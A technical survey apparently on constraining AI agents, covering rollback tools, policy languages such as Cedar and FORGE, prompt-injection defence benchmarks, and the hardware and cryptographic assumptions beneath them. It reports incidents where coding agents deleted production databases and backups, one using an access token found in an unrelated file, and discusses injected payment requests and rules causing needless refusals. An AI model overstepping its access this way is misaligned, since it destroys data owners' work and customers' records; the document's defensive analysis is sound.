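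AgentRewind, which restores an agent's context and files to an earlier state, raised GPT-5.4's success rate on 82 engineering tasks from 62 to 88 percent. When it restored only the context, the rate was 44 percent, well below the 62 percent without rewind. Starting from 50 failed attempts, agents with AgentRewind completed 30 percent and agents without it 8 percent. The benchmark told the agent which requirement it had failed, so these results don't show whether an agent would notice a mistake on its own, such as deleting the wrong invoice. AgentRewind also can't undo anything outside the working folder, such as a network request.

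Cloud operators face a harder version of the problem, because a failed repair can make an outage worse. *STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) uses separate agents to detect, diagnose and repair faults. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), STRATUS checkpoints each attempted repair, and an undo agent reverses the steps if a measure of severity shows that the repair should not be kept. On two benchmarks, STRATUS fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) uses the term transactional no-regression for the rule that a failed repair must return to a safe state. The protection this gives depends on the severity measure, since a repair that quietly corrupts data may appear to have worked.

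SagaLLM is designed for compensation across several services. It records each operation, its compensation and the later operations that depend on it. If an airline cancels a flight, the system can work out which hotel and train bookings to cancel. Chang and Geng report that when circumstances changed, it kept plans more consistent than language models working alone did.

Before an agent makes a change, POLAR searches for a sequence of steps that would undo it. It searches a table, written by a person, that shows which tools reverse or compensate for which others. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses the call if that score is below 0.8 or if it can't find a complete sequence.

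Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on three kinds of customer service task. It improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task, and a simplified version of SagaLLM's compensation list did so in seven. Four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on airline tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. But gpt-oss-120B's score on shop tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21, and POLAR blocked 150 of its attempts to process a return. The customer probably wanted many of those returns.

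A further test casts doubt on whether the search for an undo caused the gains. With Qwen3-8B on airline tasks, the full table raised the score by 0.080, while a version that led POLAR to refuse almost every change raised it by 0.087. The model may have done better simply because it made fewer changes. None of these scores measures how much harm POLAR prevented.

### Two deleted databases

In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) describes how the agent deleted two and a half years of data from an online course platform. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop.

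The mistake involved Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a state file. Grigorev had left that file on an old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to create duplicates. Grigorev told the agent to remove the duplicates and then copied the old files across. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform, and ran `terraform destroy`. This deleted the database, the network and the servers.

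The same command deleted every automatic snapshot that Grigorev could see, so the agent's credentials did allow it to delete backups. AWS support staff found another snapshot that wasn't visible in Grigorev's account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows.

The second case happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem while working on a test system and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent found a Railway access token in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete the live database and its backups with a single request.

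PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. Crane, the company's founder, spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Restoring the backup also left some newer customers paying for accounts that no longer existed in the database, because the restore didn't roll back the payment company's records.

Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API carried them out immediately. The request also deleted the entries for the customer's backups, so the backups looked unavailable. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to API requests and to the deletion of backups.

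In both cases, the customer's own backups failed because the credentials that could delete the database could also delete the backups. The data survived only because the provider had a copy that those credentials couldn't reach. An undo guarantee therefore requires that the agent can't delete backups, shorten how long the company keeps them, or cancel the delay before a deletion.

The delay also protects only against the requests it covers. In a Railway support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data with a command inside the database asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS got. A reply explained that the safeguard applied to deleting whole volumes, a very different case. Protecting invoices from deletion would likewise help little if the agent could still overwrite them.

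Grigorev now keeps some backups outside Terraform's control and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that the data is there.

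## Policy languages: rules evaluated before each action

The invoice company now has a growing list of restrictions. The agent may pay only approved suppliers, may not pay more than $500 at a time, and may not touch the backups. If programmers write each restriction into the code of a different tool, nobody can easily tell what the agent is allowed to do overall. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cedar* that such code is also easy to get wrong, since one missing "not" can reverse a permission check.

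A policy language moves the restrictions into a separate list of rules. A program called a rule engine acts as the reference monitor and checks each tool call against the rules.

### How a rule engine decides

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). It describes a request by its principal (who is asking), action, resource (what the action affects) and context (other details). When the request comes from an agent, the context includes the arguments of the tool call, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. This rule lets the invoice agent pay approved suppliers up to $500, with amounts in cents:

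```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoices",
  action == Action::"PaySupplier",
  resource in SupplierList::"approved"
) when {
  context.amount > 0 && context.amount <= 50000
};
```

A second rule stops payments to any supplier whose new bank details nobody has confirmed:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"PaySupplier",
  resource
) when { resource.detailsUnconfirmed };
```

The engine combines the rules in this way:

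allowed ⇔ at least one permit rule matches, and no forbid rule matches

A $480 payment to Acme, an approved supplier, matches the permit rule and goes through. If Acme has just changed its bank details, both rules match and the forbid rule overrides the permit rule. The injected request for $4,800 matches no permit rule, so the engine refuses it by default. The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision. AWS has proved these properties of Cedar's decision procedure for a model of Cedar written in Lean, and Cedar's developers test the working code against that model with large numbers of random inputs.

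Refusing by default does not make every rule fail-closed. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar's engine ignores any rule that causes an error. This is safe for a permit rule, because the request loses a reason for approval, but ignoring a forbid rule removes a restriction. If Acme's record has no `detailsUnconfirmed` field, the second rule causes an error and the payment goes ahead.

Cedar's validator can catch this mistake before anyone uses the rules. The company gives it a schema listing the fields in each kind of record, and it rejects any rule that reads an optional field without first checking that the field exists. The rule's author still has to decide what a missing field means. A safer version of the rule forbids the payment `unless { resource has detailsConfirmed && resource.detailsConfirmed }`, so a missing field blocks the payment. The software around the engine also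 has to refuse the call if the engine crashes or doesn't answer.

### What static analysis can prove

Rice's theorem implies that no checker can decide whether an arbitrary payment script stays under $500. Cedar avoids this problem by being much less powerful than a general programming language. Its rules have no general loops and can't change anything, so a tool can translate a set of rules exactly into a logical formula. An SMT solver can then find values that make the formula true or prove that none exist.

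To check the payment limit, the company has the solver search for a request over 50,000 cents that the rules allow. The two rules above allow no such request, so the solver proves that the limit holds for every amount and every possible supplier record, whereas testing could cover only a sample. If someone later added a permit rule for urgent invoices and forgot the limit, the solver would return a counterexample, such as an urgent payment of $4,800.

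The same method can compare two versions of a policy. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, someone rewrites the rules for a to-do list application and expects them to mean the same thing. The solver finds an intern who could list their own to-do lists under the old rules but not under the new ones. In their tests, translating and solving such questions took 75 milliseconds on average. AWS released tools for this in 2025 and describes them in *Introducing Cedar Analysis*.

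These proofs are about the rules alone, so complete mediation still has to come from the system around them.

### Rules that depend on earlier events

Suppose the company wants the agent to pay an invoice only after a manager has approved it. The agent requests the payment at 10 a.m., the manager approves it at 11, and the agent requests it again at noon. Cedar is stateless, which means that it keeps no record of earlier events. Its decision depends only on the request q, the data D supplied with it, and the rules R:

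decision = f(q, D, R)

The two requests differ only in the time, which doesn't indicate whether the manager has approved anything. If D is also the same, Cedar has to return the same decision both times. Cedar can't enforce "only after approval" unless other software records the approval and includes it in D. That software also has to mark each approval as used.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses this approach for an agent that handles medical records. A program outside Cedar reads the history and sets flags such as "the user has confirmed this write" and "the last tool call failed", and the Cedar rules read only these flags. One flag records that the user has checked the patient's allergies. According to a comment in the published rules, the program sets it when a user's message matches a pattern of words such as "checked",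 "reviewed" or "none". A message that uses one of those words about something else might also set the flag. The program that sets the flags is therefore part of the trusted computing base.

AWS has since developed Dogwood, which adds conditions on earlier events to Cedar. InfoQ (2026) reports that every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that allows a transfer only to an account that the agent looked up within the last hour, and another that makes each approval valid for one transfer. The second rule treats an approval as used once a transfer has completed, so as written it seems to allow two transfers on one approval if they are requested at almost the same moment. Reservations solve the same timing problem for budgets.

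Another example in the documentation blocks transfers once their total within five minutes reaches 3,000. AWS warns that its session-based limits can't stop a determined caller. The total covers a single session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so the caller can reset the total by starting a new session. A rule that requires two approvals counts them without checking that they came from different people, so one manager could approve twice.

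These rules all depend on an accurate record of events. According to InfoQ, anyone running Dogwood independently would need trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, among other things. The interpreter AWS published is for trying out the language, not for production use.

*Sapien* (2026) instead uses policies that describe whole sequences of tool calls. A policy allows a call only if the history, with that call added, could begin a permitted sequence. A policy can also have a language model judge some conditions, but those conditions are then no longer hard invariants.

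### Earlier rule languages for agents

By 2024, *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* had proposed checking an agent's state against written rules before each action. Two better-known designs followed in 2025.

*AgentSpec* (2025) defines rules that each have a trigger, conditions and a response. For example, when the agent tries to make a payment above a threshold, the software asks the user to confirm it. A rule can also have the agent examine its own plan, but this gives no guarantee because it relies on the model.

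*Progent* (2025) allows or forbids a tool call based on its arguments, and a rule can specify what to do when it blocks a call. Some rules apply to every task, and a language model can write others for each user request and revise them as tool results arrive. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hidden instructions in a tool's result could lead this model to loosen the rules.

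### FORGE: rules about what influenced an action

A plain list of past events doesn't show which ones could have affected a payment. If several agents work at once, one may read a malicious email while another pays an unrelated invoice. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which records these influences in an event graph. Each message, tool call and result is a node, and an arrow from one event to another means the first may have influenced the second.

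Rules in FORGE use Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases. These rules would stop the invoice agent from sending the bank statement to an outsider under the influence of a supplier's email:

```
Untrusted(x) :- SupplierEmail(x).
Untrusted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Untrusted(y).
Secret(x)    :- BankStatement(x).
Secret(x)    :- DependsOn(x, y), Secret(y).
Deny(a)      :- OutsideEmail(a), Untrusted(a), Secret(a).
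```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The second rule is recursive. It defines untrusted events in terms of other untrusted events, so it follows influence through any number of steps.

Suppose the agent reads Acme's email and the bank statement, then asks to send Acme an email. The request depends on both, so the engine marks it as untrusted and secret. The engine then applies both marks to the outgoing email, and the last rule blocks it.

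FORGE can also express the approval rule that Cedar can't express without outside help:

```
Deny(a) :- Payment(a, i), not Approved(i).
```

Here `i` is an invoice, and other rules derive `Approved(i)` from the record of a manager's decision. As in Cedar, a denial overrides any permission. If no rule allows or denies an action, FORGE applies a default the company has chosen.

Evaluation always ends because Datalog rules can't create new events or other objects. With 100 events in the graph, the engine can mark at most 100 as untrusted. More generally, if the data contains c distinct values, a relation with k arguments can contain at most c^k facts. The engine stops after the first round of evaluation that adds no new facts, and it must reach such a round because only finitely many facts are possible.

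A rule such as "i is approved if i is not approved" would have no consistent answer. FORGE therefore uses stratified negation, which bans definitions that depend, directly or indirectly, on their own negation. The engine works out every approval before it applies any rule containing `not Approved`. FORGE also lets rules call outside functions, including text classifiers, but the termination argument doesn't cover those calls.

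The guarantee is that an action never runs if the policy derives a denial for it. This requires complete mediation and a graph that accurately records events and their influences. An unnecessary arrow in the graph may block a harmless action, while a missing one can hide an attack. FORGE intercepts calls made through supported agent frameworks and two common web libraries, but a program that opens its own network connection bypasses it.

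Palumbo and colleagues tested an approval rule on a group of agents that assess whether drugs cause particular side effects. The rule requires an agent to get a supervisor's approval before looking up official drug labels. The agents made 40 unauthorised lookups in 15 runs without FORGE and none in 15 runs with it. All the final answers were correct in both cases, and the average run took 67 seconds with FORGE and 59 without.

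The table compares two policies on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. One followed FIDES and blocked consequential actions once untrusted text had entered the context. The other, a provenance policy, checked whether the user had asked for the action and where its target came from. The results shown are from runs in which the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

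| Additional defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model chooses the permitted tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with the provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The provenance policy was about as secure as the FIDES policy, and the agent completed nearly twice as many tasks under it. But the agent still failed about a quarter of the tasks it had completed without FORGE. Choosing tools in advance led to fewer failures and stopped most attacks. It would help the invoice agent less, because that agent needs the payment tool for its ordinary work and an attacker could misuse the same tool.

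AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even if FORGE blocked every harmful call. Without those cases, the attack success rate under the provenance policy falls to 0.2 percent. The remaining attacks affected the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check in this test.

### How many requirements can rules enforce?

On τ²-bench, the customer service benchmark, FORGE's rules instead raised the success rate, from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on shop tasks. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, a broader study of rules that ordinary code can enforce.

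They began by reviewing 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents. Of these, 61 percent gave the agent no safety or security requirements, and another 24 percent gave only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining it. In total, 85 percent stated no requirement that anyone could verify. One benchmark for sales software required the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, a question about whether a sales lead was qualified, but to answer a nearly identical question in another task, so no single rule could satisfy both.

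Hong and colleagues then examined the requirements for three agents: an airline assistant, a car's voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so they used language models to write one with 88 rules. After they removed statements that weren't requirements on the agent, 126 requirements remained across the three benchmarks. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of these, or 74 percent.

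Simple checks were enough for 95 percent of the 93 requirements. Most compared values before a tool ran, for example to confirm that the person cancelling a ticket was its owner. Others required data in a fixed format, used ordinary code to ask the user for confirmation, or replaced the model's reply with a standard message. The other five requirements needed rules about the order of events or the flow of information, and all came from the medical policy.

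Hong and colleagues wrote these checks and ran the agents with and without enforcement. In the runs without it, the agents still had the full policy in their instructions, and the checks recorded violations but didn't block them.

| Benchmark | Model | Runs that broke a rule without enforcement | Tasks completed without enforcement | Tasks completed with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (τ²-bench) | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
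| Airline (τ²-bench) | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant (CAR-bench) | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records (MedAgentBench) | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The highest violation rate was 78 percent, for a medical agent that had general-purpose web tools and dealt with users who tried to manipulate it. The rates include some runs in which the agent couldn't supply information that a check needed, such as the customer's identity. With enforcement, the rate was zero by design, because the checks refused every call that broke a rule they covered.

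Task completion didn't fall on any benchmark. The gains on the airline benchmark were small enough to be due to chance, but those on the other two were statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that the agent learns from a refusal what it did wrong, so it can correct the call and try again.

The type of rule probably matters too. A business rule often helps define the correct result. If an airline doesn't refund flights that have already departed, an agent that tries to issue such a refund has failed the task anyway, and blocking the refund gives it another chance. The AgentDojo policies restrict actions because an attacker might have caused them, so they also block some actions the user wanted. The invoice company should expect little loss from a rule against paying the same invoice twice, but more from a rule against using bank details that arrived by email.

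### Requirements that resist enforcement

Hong and colleagues found four kinds of requirement that their methods couldn't enforce:

- **Style**, such as staying neutral in a conversation with a patient.
- **No invented information.** Code can check a payment date against the ledger if the date is in a fixed field, but not every claim in a free-form email.
- **Following a procedure**, such as asking for a customer's details before the details of the trip. A gate on tool calls can delay a booking, but it can't make the agent ask its questions in a particular order.
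- **Common-sense judgement**, such as offering compensation only if the customer "explicitly asks for it". Someone has to decide whether "This ruined my holiday, what will you do about it?" counts.

Rewriting the requirement sometimes helps. An engineer could split the booking procedure between two agents, so that the second starts only when the first has collected the customer's details. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". A program can check this easily, but the rule would block compensation for most customers who deserve it.

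Writing enforceable rules is harder for open-ended agents. An airline assistant has a fixed job and a small set of tools, so its developers can decide when each tool may run. All five benchmarks with verifiable rules for the whole agent were for specialised agents like this one, and none of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules.

A general-purpose agent may use any website, run any command and combine tools in ways that its developers didn't foresee. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls one result a semantic gap, because people state rules in terms of what they want while software processes low-level operations. The rule "Don't delete last year's invoices" takes a single check on the invoice agent's filing tool, but for an agent that writes its own programs, it has to cover every command that could delete, move or overwrite a file. Even a complete list of operations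 wouldn't define words such as "sensitive" and "harmful".

### Translating a medical policy into Cedar

Hong and colleagues wrote code by hand for 23 of the 88 medical rules. Some of the others needed medical knowledge that the team didn't have, and many were unenforceable. Writing rules by hand is slow, so companies may prefer to have a language model translate their existing instructions. AWS already offers this in a commercial service (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

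Mondl and colleagues tried automatic translation on the same 88-rule policy. Their process has four steps:

1. A program creates a Cedar schema from the definitions of the agent's tools.
2. Gemini 3 Pro drafts Cedar rules from the policy, the agent's instructions and the schema.
3. Cedar's own tools check the draft for syntax errors, references to fields that don't exist, rules that can never have any effect, and contradictions.
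4. A second language model judges whether the draft matches the original text. If either check finds a problem, the first model revises the draft.

They also had Claude Opus 4.7 convert restrictions from Hong and colleagues' code into Cedar. They then replayed recorded runs from the earlier study through the combined rules, including runs that had passed the 23 handwritten checks.

Cedar blocked at least one action in 167 of the 300 ordinary runs with those checks. Most of the other runs only read data. Of the 86 runs that tried to change a medical record, Cedar blocked 85. In the adversarial tests, it blocked 42 of 49 runs that had passed the earlier checks.

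Mondl and colleagues attribute the extra blocking to the policy's wider coverage, which is probably part of the explanation. But they didn't measure whether the agents could still do their jobs, so their figures don't distinguish real violations from needless refusals. None of the 300 ordinary tasks was designed to tempt the agent into breaking a rule. Rules that stop 85 of 86 attempts to update a record could make a medical assistant almost useless.

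The published rules suggest how needless refusals could arise. Two rules block any write unless a flag shows that the agent restated the patient's identity and the user confirmed the write. Each rule fired 416 times. The earlier system had its own confirmation step. If the flag did not register that step, the rules would refuse a write the user had confirmed, just as they would if the agent had skipped the step.

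Another rule blocks every tool call after a tool has returned an error. The original policy required the agent to stop, report the failure and suggest safe next steps. The Cedar version could also block the corrected second attempts that Hong and colleagues credit for their agents' better results.

Two further rules concern medical orders. One, which came from the earlier code, rejects any order with a stated priority other than "stat" (urgent). The other rejects urgent orders unless the user asked for urgency. These rules block every order marked "routine". Cedar's check for contradictions wouldn't necessarily catch this, because an urgent order satisfies both rules when the user asked for urgency.

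### The specification gap

A correct engine enforces a wrong rule as reliably as a right one. If the company's permit rule sets the limit at 500,000 cents instead of 50,000, Cedar will approve a $5,000 payment every time. No proof about the engine can reveal the mistake, because the engine is applying the rule as written.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives a standard for a correct translation. Let N be the instructions in plain language and P the formal policy. For every situation s that the system can reach and every action a,

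N permits a in s ⇔ P permits a in s

A program can compute the right-hand side, but the left-hand side has no exact answer because people can reasonably disagree about what an instruction permits. A language model can give an opinion, but then the check has the same uncertainty as the translation. If a company uses one model to draft its rules and another to approve them, it brings back the unpredictability that the rules were meant to remove.

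The risk is greatest when a model writes rules during a task, since the agent may start acting on them before anyone reads them. Palumbo and colleagues require the policy to be fixed before the agent starts. FORGE can use a language model to translate that policy into rules, but they recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the original text. They acknowledge that this makes FORGE less flexible, since it can't write a suitable policy for a new kind of task by itself.

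Human review is the most direct remedy. Mondl and colleagues chose Cedar partly because security engineers can read and audit its rules. A reviewer could notice the extra zero in the payment limit, or ask why every medical order has to be urgent. But to learn what the allergy flag means, the reviewer also has to read the program that sets it. And people who review hundreds of generated rules will probably miss some errors.

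Static analysis lets a reviewer check precise questions about the whole policy, such as whether any payment above $500 can pass, or whether any routine order can. The answers cover interactions between rules that are easy to miss when reading the rules one at a time. But the reviewer has to choose the questions, so the analysis helps only with problems that somebody has thought of. *RAISE* (2026) uses symbolic evaluation of this kind to train models to write better Cedar policies. That should reduce mistakes, but it can't prove that a new policy matches what a particular company wants.

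Cedar's structure also offers a way to limit the damage from a bad draft, because adding a forbid rule can only remove permissions. The company could write its few permit rules by hand and let a model draft only forbid rules. A simple program can check that each drafted rule is a forbid rule by looking at its first word. A mistake in the draft might then stop a legitimate payment, but it couldn't authorise one that the permit rules don't already allow.

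Hong and colleagues recommend giving agents narrower tasks, so that people can list the requirements in advance. The invoice agent suits this approach because it has only a few tools. The company might require a person to add each new supplier and confirm each change of bank details, leaving the agent to handle routine invoices. This would delay some payments but replace the rule "pay only genuine suppliers" with a list that a program can check.

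## What the constraints rest on: isolation, hardware, cryptography and configuration

When the rule engine rejects the injected request for $4,800, the decision is stored as a few bits in memory. The money stays in the company's account only if everything between those bits and the bank works as its designers expected.

Suppose the engine runs inside a tool gateway, the program that receives the agent's tool calls. The gateway signs a short token for each payment the rules allow. The payment service runs on another machine and pays whenever it receives a valid token. The gateway therefore refuses a payment by withholding its signature, and that refusal depends on five levels of machinery.

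| Level | Assumption | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | It applies the rules to the payment that the agent requested | The gateway passes on the amount in dollars, but the rule expects cents |
| Tool gateway | Every payment request goes through it | The agent has another route to the bank |
| Operating system | The agent's programs can't read or change the gateway's memory and files | A bug in the code that keeps programs apart |
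| Processor and memory | The hardware behaves as its documentation describes | A stored bit changes although no program wrote to it |
| Signature scheme | Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key | Someone finds a fast way to forge signatures |

The first assumption is easy to break by accident, as the mix of cents and dollars in AP2's documentation suggests.

Every guarantee in the earlier sections has this form:

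(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) ⇒ invariant

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but people need other evidence that each assumption is true of the machines they use. If five independent assumptions each had a 99 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be about 95 percent. A failure low in the table can also make the upper levels irrelevant. For example, an attacker who can forge a signature can send a token straight to the payment service, and the rule engine never evaluates the request.

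### Keeping the agent away from the gateway

The privileged core of an operating system, the kernel, gives each running program (a process) its own set of memory addresses. The processor translates these addresses through a page table, which only the kernel may change. If the gateway's signing key is at a location that doesn't appear in the agent's page table, the agent's process has no address for reading the key. The process has to make a system call to open a file or network connection, and the kernel checks its permissions before acting.

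This separation depends on the kernel being correct. Linux has more than 300 system calls and tens of millions of lines of code, although any one machine runs only part of that code. A mistake in code that the agent's process can reach may give that process control of the whole machine. Containers, a common way to package software, share a single kernel, so they carry the same risk.

Virtual machines add another barrier. A program called a hypervisor gives each one its own kernel and simulated hardware. If the agent and the gateway run in separate virtual machines, an agent that takes over its own kernel must still exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or the simulated devices to reach the gateway.

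*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as a potential attacker of these layers too, so every interface the model can reach has to withstand deliberate misuse. This is a demanding standard for a company's internal tools, whose programmers usually expect users to make mistakes but not to attack. An agent that can write and run code could try many unusual requests, either because of an injected instruction or because it is looking for a way around an error.

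The gateway should therefore run outside the agent's environment. Mehta and Agarwal (2026) draw this lesson in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, based on a year of running a Microsoft agent that maintains cloud systems. They assume that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing and warn that a control within its reach is "one tool call away from being bypassed".

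### What the seL4 proof covers

For a small kernel, a proof can replace much of this trust. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) verified seL4, a kernel that does little more than manage memory, schedule processes and pass messages between them. File systems and most device drivers run outside it as ordinary processes, so a bug in one of them doesn't automatically give an attacker control of the whole machine.

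They wrote a formal specification of what each system call should do. Then they proved, with a program that checks every step of the argument, that the kernel's code never does anything else:

behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours that the specification allows

Therefore, no sequence of system calls can crash the kernel or make it write past the end of a buffer. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 200,000 lines.

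The specification could still have described an insecure kernel. Later proofs showed that the kernel enforces access rules based on capabilities. A process can change only the memory its capabilities allow, and can learn about other processes' data only through channels those capabilities permit. Another proof linked the C code to the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler for the versions that proof covers.

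The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. The proofs apply to particular processors and settings. Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the page tables, so separate hardware has to restrict them. The secrecy proof doesn't cover leaks through timing.

The proofs also don't cover the programs that run on the kernel. If the gateway has a bug that treats cents as dollars, it will have the same bug on seL4. And if whoever sets up the system gives the agent's process a capability to the gateway's memory, a correct kernel will let the agent read the signing key.

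### Where hardware differed from its description

Proofs about software rely on a model of the machine that runs it. Two assumptions in the usual model turned out to be false for computers already in wide use.

Isolation depends on memory changing only when something writes to it. A computer's main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells packed closely in rows. Reading one row repeatedly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) reports such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules tested.

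A single bit flip could undo the payment limit. The computer stores the limit of 50,000 cents in binary. If the digit worth 524,288 changes from 0 to 1, the limit becomes 574,288 cents, or $5,742.88, and the request for $4,800 passes. A random flip in exactly that digit is very unlikely. But in 2015, researchers at Google showed that a program could use such flips to gain control of the kernel, because page tables are stored in the same memory as everything else.

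Memory with error correction stores extra bits that typically let it repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Three flips may go unnoticed. Error correction therefore makes failures much rarer, but it relies on the assumption that no more than two bits in a block will flip at once, and whether that holds depends on the chip.

Designers' other assumption was that work a processor discards has no effect on security. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results. But the discarded work can change which data is in the cache, a small and fast memory, and another program can detect the change by timing its own reads. In January 2018, researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, attacks in which programs could use these traces to infer data they had no permission to read.

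Neither discovery revealed a mistake in the steps of the seL4 proofs, but an assumption behind the proofs was false on the affected machines. For the invoice company, the worst result would be a leak of the signing key, since anyone who had it could approve any payment. The company can keep the key in a separate device that signs tokens without releasing the key. The device would still sign whatever a compromised gateway sent it, but the attacker couldn't copy the key and use it later.

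### Signatures and hard problems

A signature scheme has a private key for signing and a public key for checking signatures. In the usual definition of security, the attacker may choose any number of messages and see valid signatures on them, and wins by producing a valid signature on a new message. A scheme is secure if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

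Nobody has proved this outright for any practical scheme. For many schemes, cryptographers have proved a conditional statement instead:

an efficient way to forge signatures ⇒ an efficient way to solve problem X

One such problem uses points on an elliptic curve, which can be added together by a fixed rule. The private key is a large number k. The public key is the point Q found by adding k copies of a starting point G together, written Q = kG. Calculating Q from k is quick. For a typical curve, the best published general method of finding k from Q on an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. At a billion billion steps a second, that would take around ten trillion years.

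A better algorithm could reduce that number enormously, and nobody has proved that none exists. A proof that no fast algorithm can find k would also prove P ≠ NP, the still unproven conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. A large enough quantum computer could find k quickly with an algorithm known since the 1990s, so standards bodies have been adopting "post-quantum" schemes based on other problems.

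The evidence for a signature scheme is therefore that many capable people have tried to break it and failed. This is more like the evidence for a car's brakes than the proof of the payment cap.

### The findings of December 2026

AI has added many capable attempts to break cryptography. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't remove them as it would a programming mistake.

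According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on different mathematics. They are also unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, a branch of mathematics used in several post-quantum schemes. But the two companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods, so the invoice company can't tell whether its tokens depend on an affected scheme, or whether the weaknesses concern signatures at all.

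Both companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner. They know the details and have apparently decided that waiting is risky. Knowing this is probably more useful to the invoice company than the assurance that nothing will happen immediately.

The statement describes the normal way of gaining confidence in cryptography: "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Newer schemes have had less time to do this. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected. As *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, the attack runs in a few hours against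 a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone can confirm it by running the code and checking that it recovers keys. The result doesn't imply that NIST's standards will fail, but "post-quantum" describes only the attack a scheme's designers had in mind, and other attacks may exist.

### Replacing a signature scheme

Any scheme might fail, so the company needs to be able to replace the one it uses. For signed permissions, it has to change the software that checks them. If the gateway switches to a new scheme but the payment service still accepts the old one for compatibility, an attacker who can forge old signatures can still approve payments. Short expiry times don't help much, because the attacker can forge a new token with a later expiry time.

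The payment service therefore has to decide which schemes count, and it must not take this decision from the token itself. During a transition, it can require two signatures:

valid ⇔ the old signature is valid and the new signature is valid

A forger then has to break both schemes. Requiring either signature would have the opposite effect, since the forger could choose the weaker one.

The company controls both the gateway and the payment service, so it could make this change in days if its software doesn't have one scheme built into every part. Mandates are harder to change because merchants, credential providers and card networks all check them. If one merchant can't read the new signatures, the company has to choose between losing that merchant and accepting the old scheme for longer. A blockchain's rules define the signatures its payments depend on, so a single company can't replace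 them.

Old signatures also matter as evidence. If a mandate is the only record that a manager approved a purchase, and someone later learns how to forge signatures, the company can't show that the mandate is genuine. With encryption, an attacker can record a message today and read it after the scheme fails. A forged token is useful only while some service still accepts it, so replacing the scheme in time fully protects future payments.

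### Configuration as an assumption

A correct kernel, a sound processor and an unbroken signature scheme protect the company only if someone has connected them as the proof describes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists people among the weak points of any secure system, since administrators can write overly permissive policies and users can approve requests they don't understand. Two leading AI companies had serious failures of this kind in 2026.

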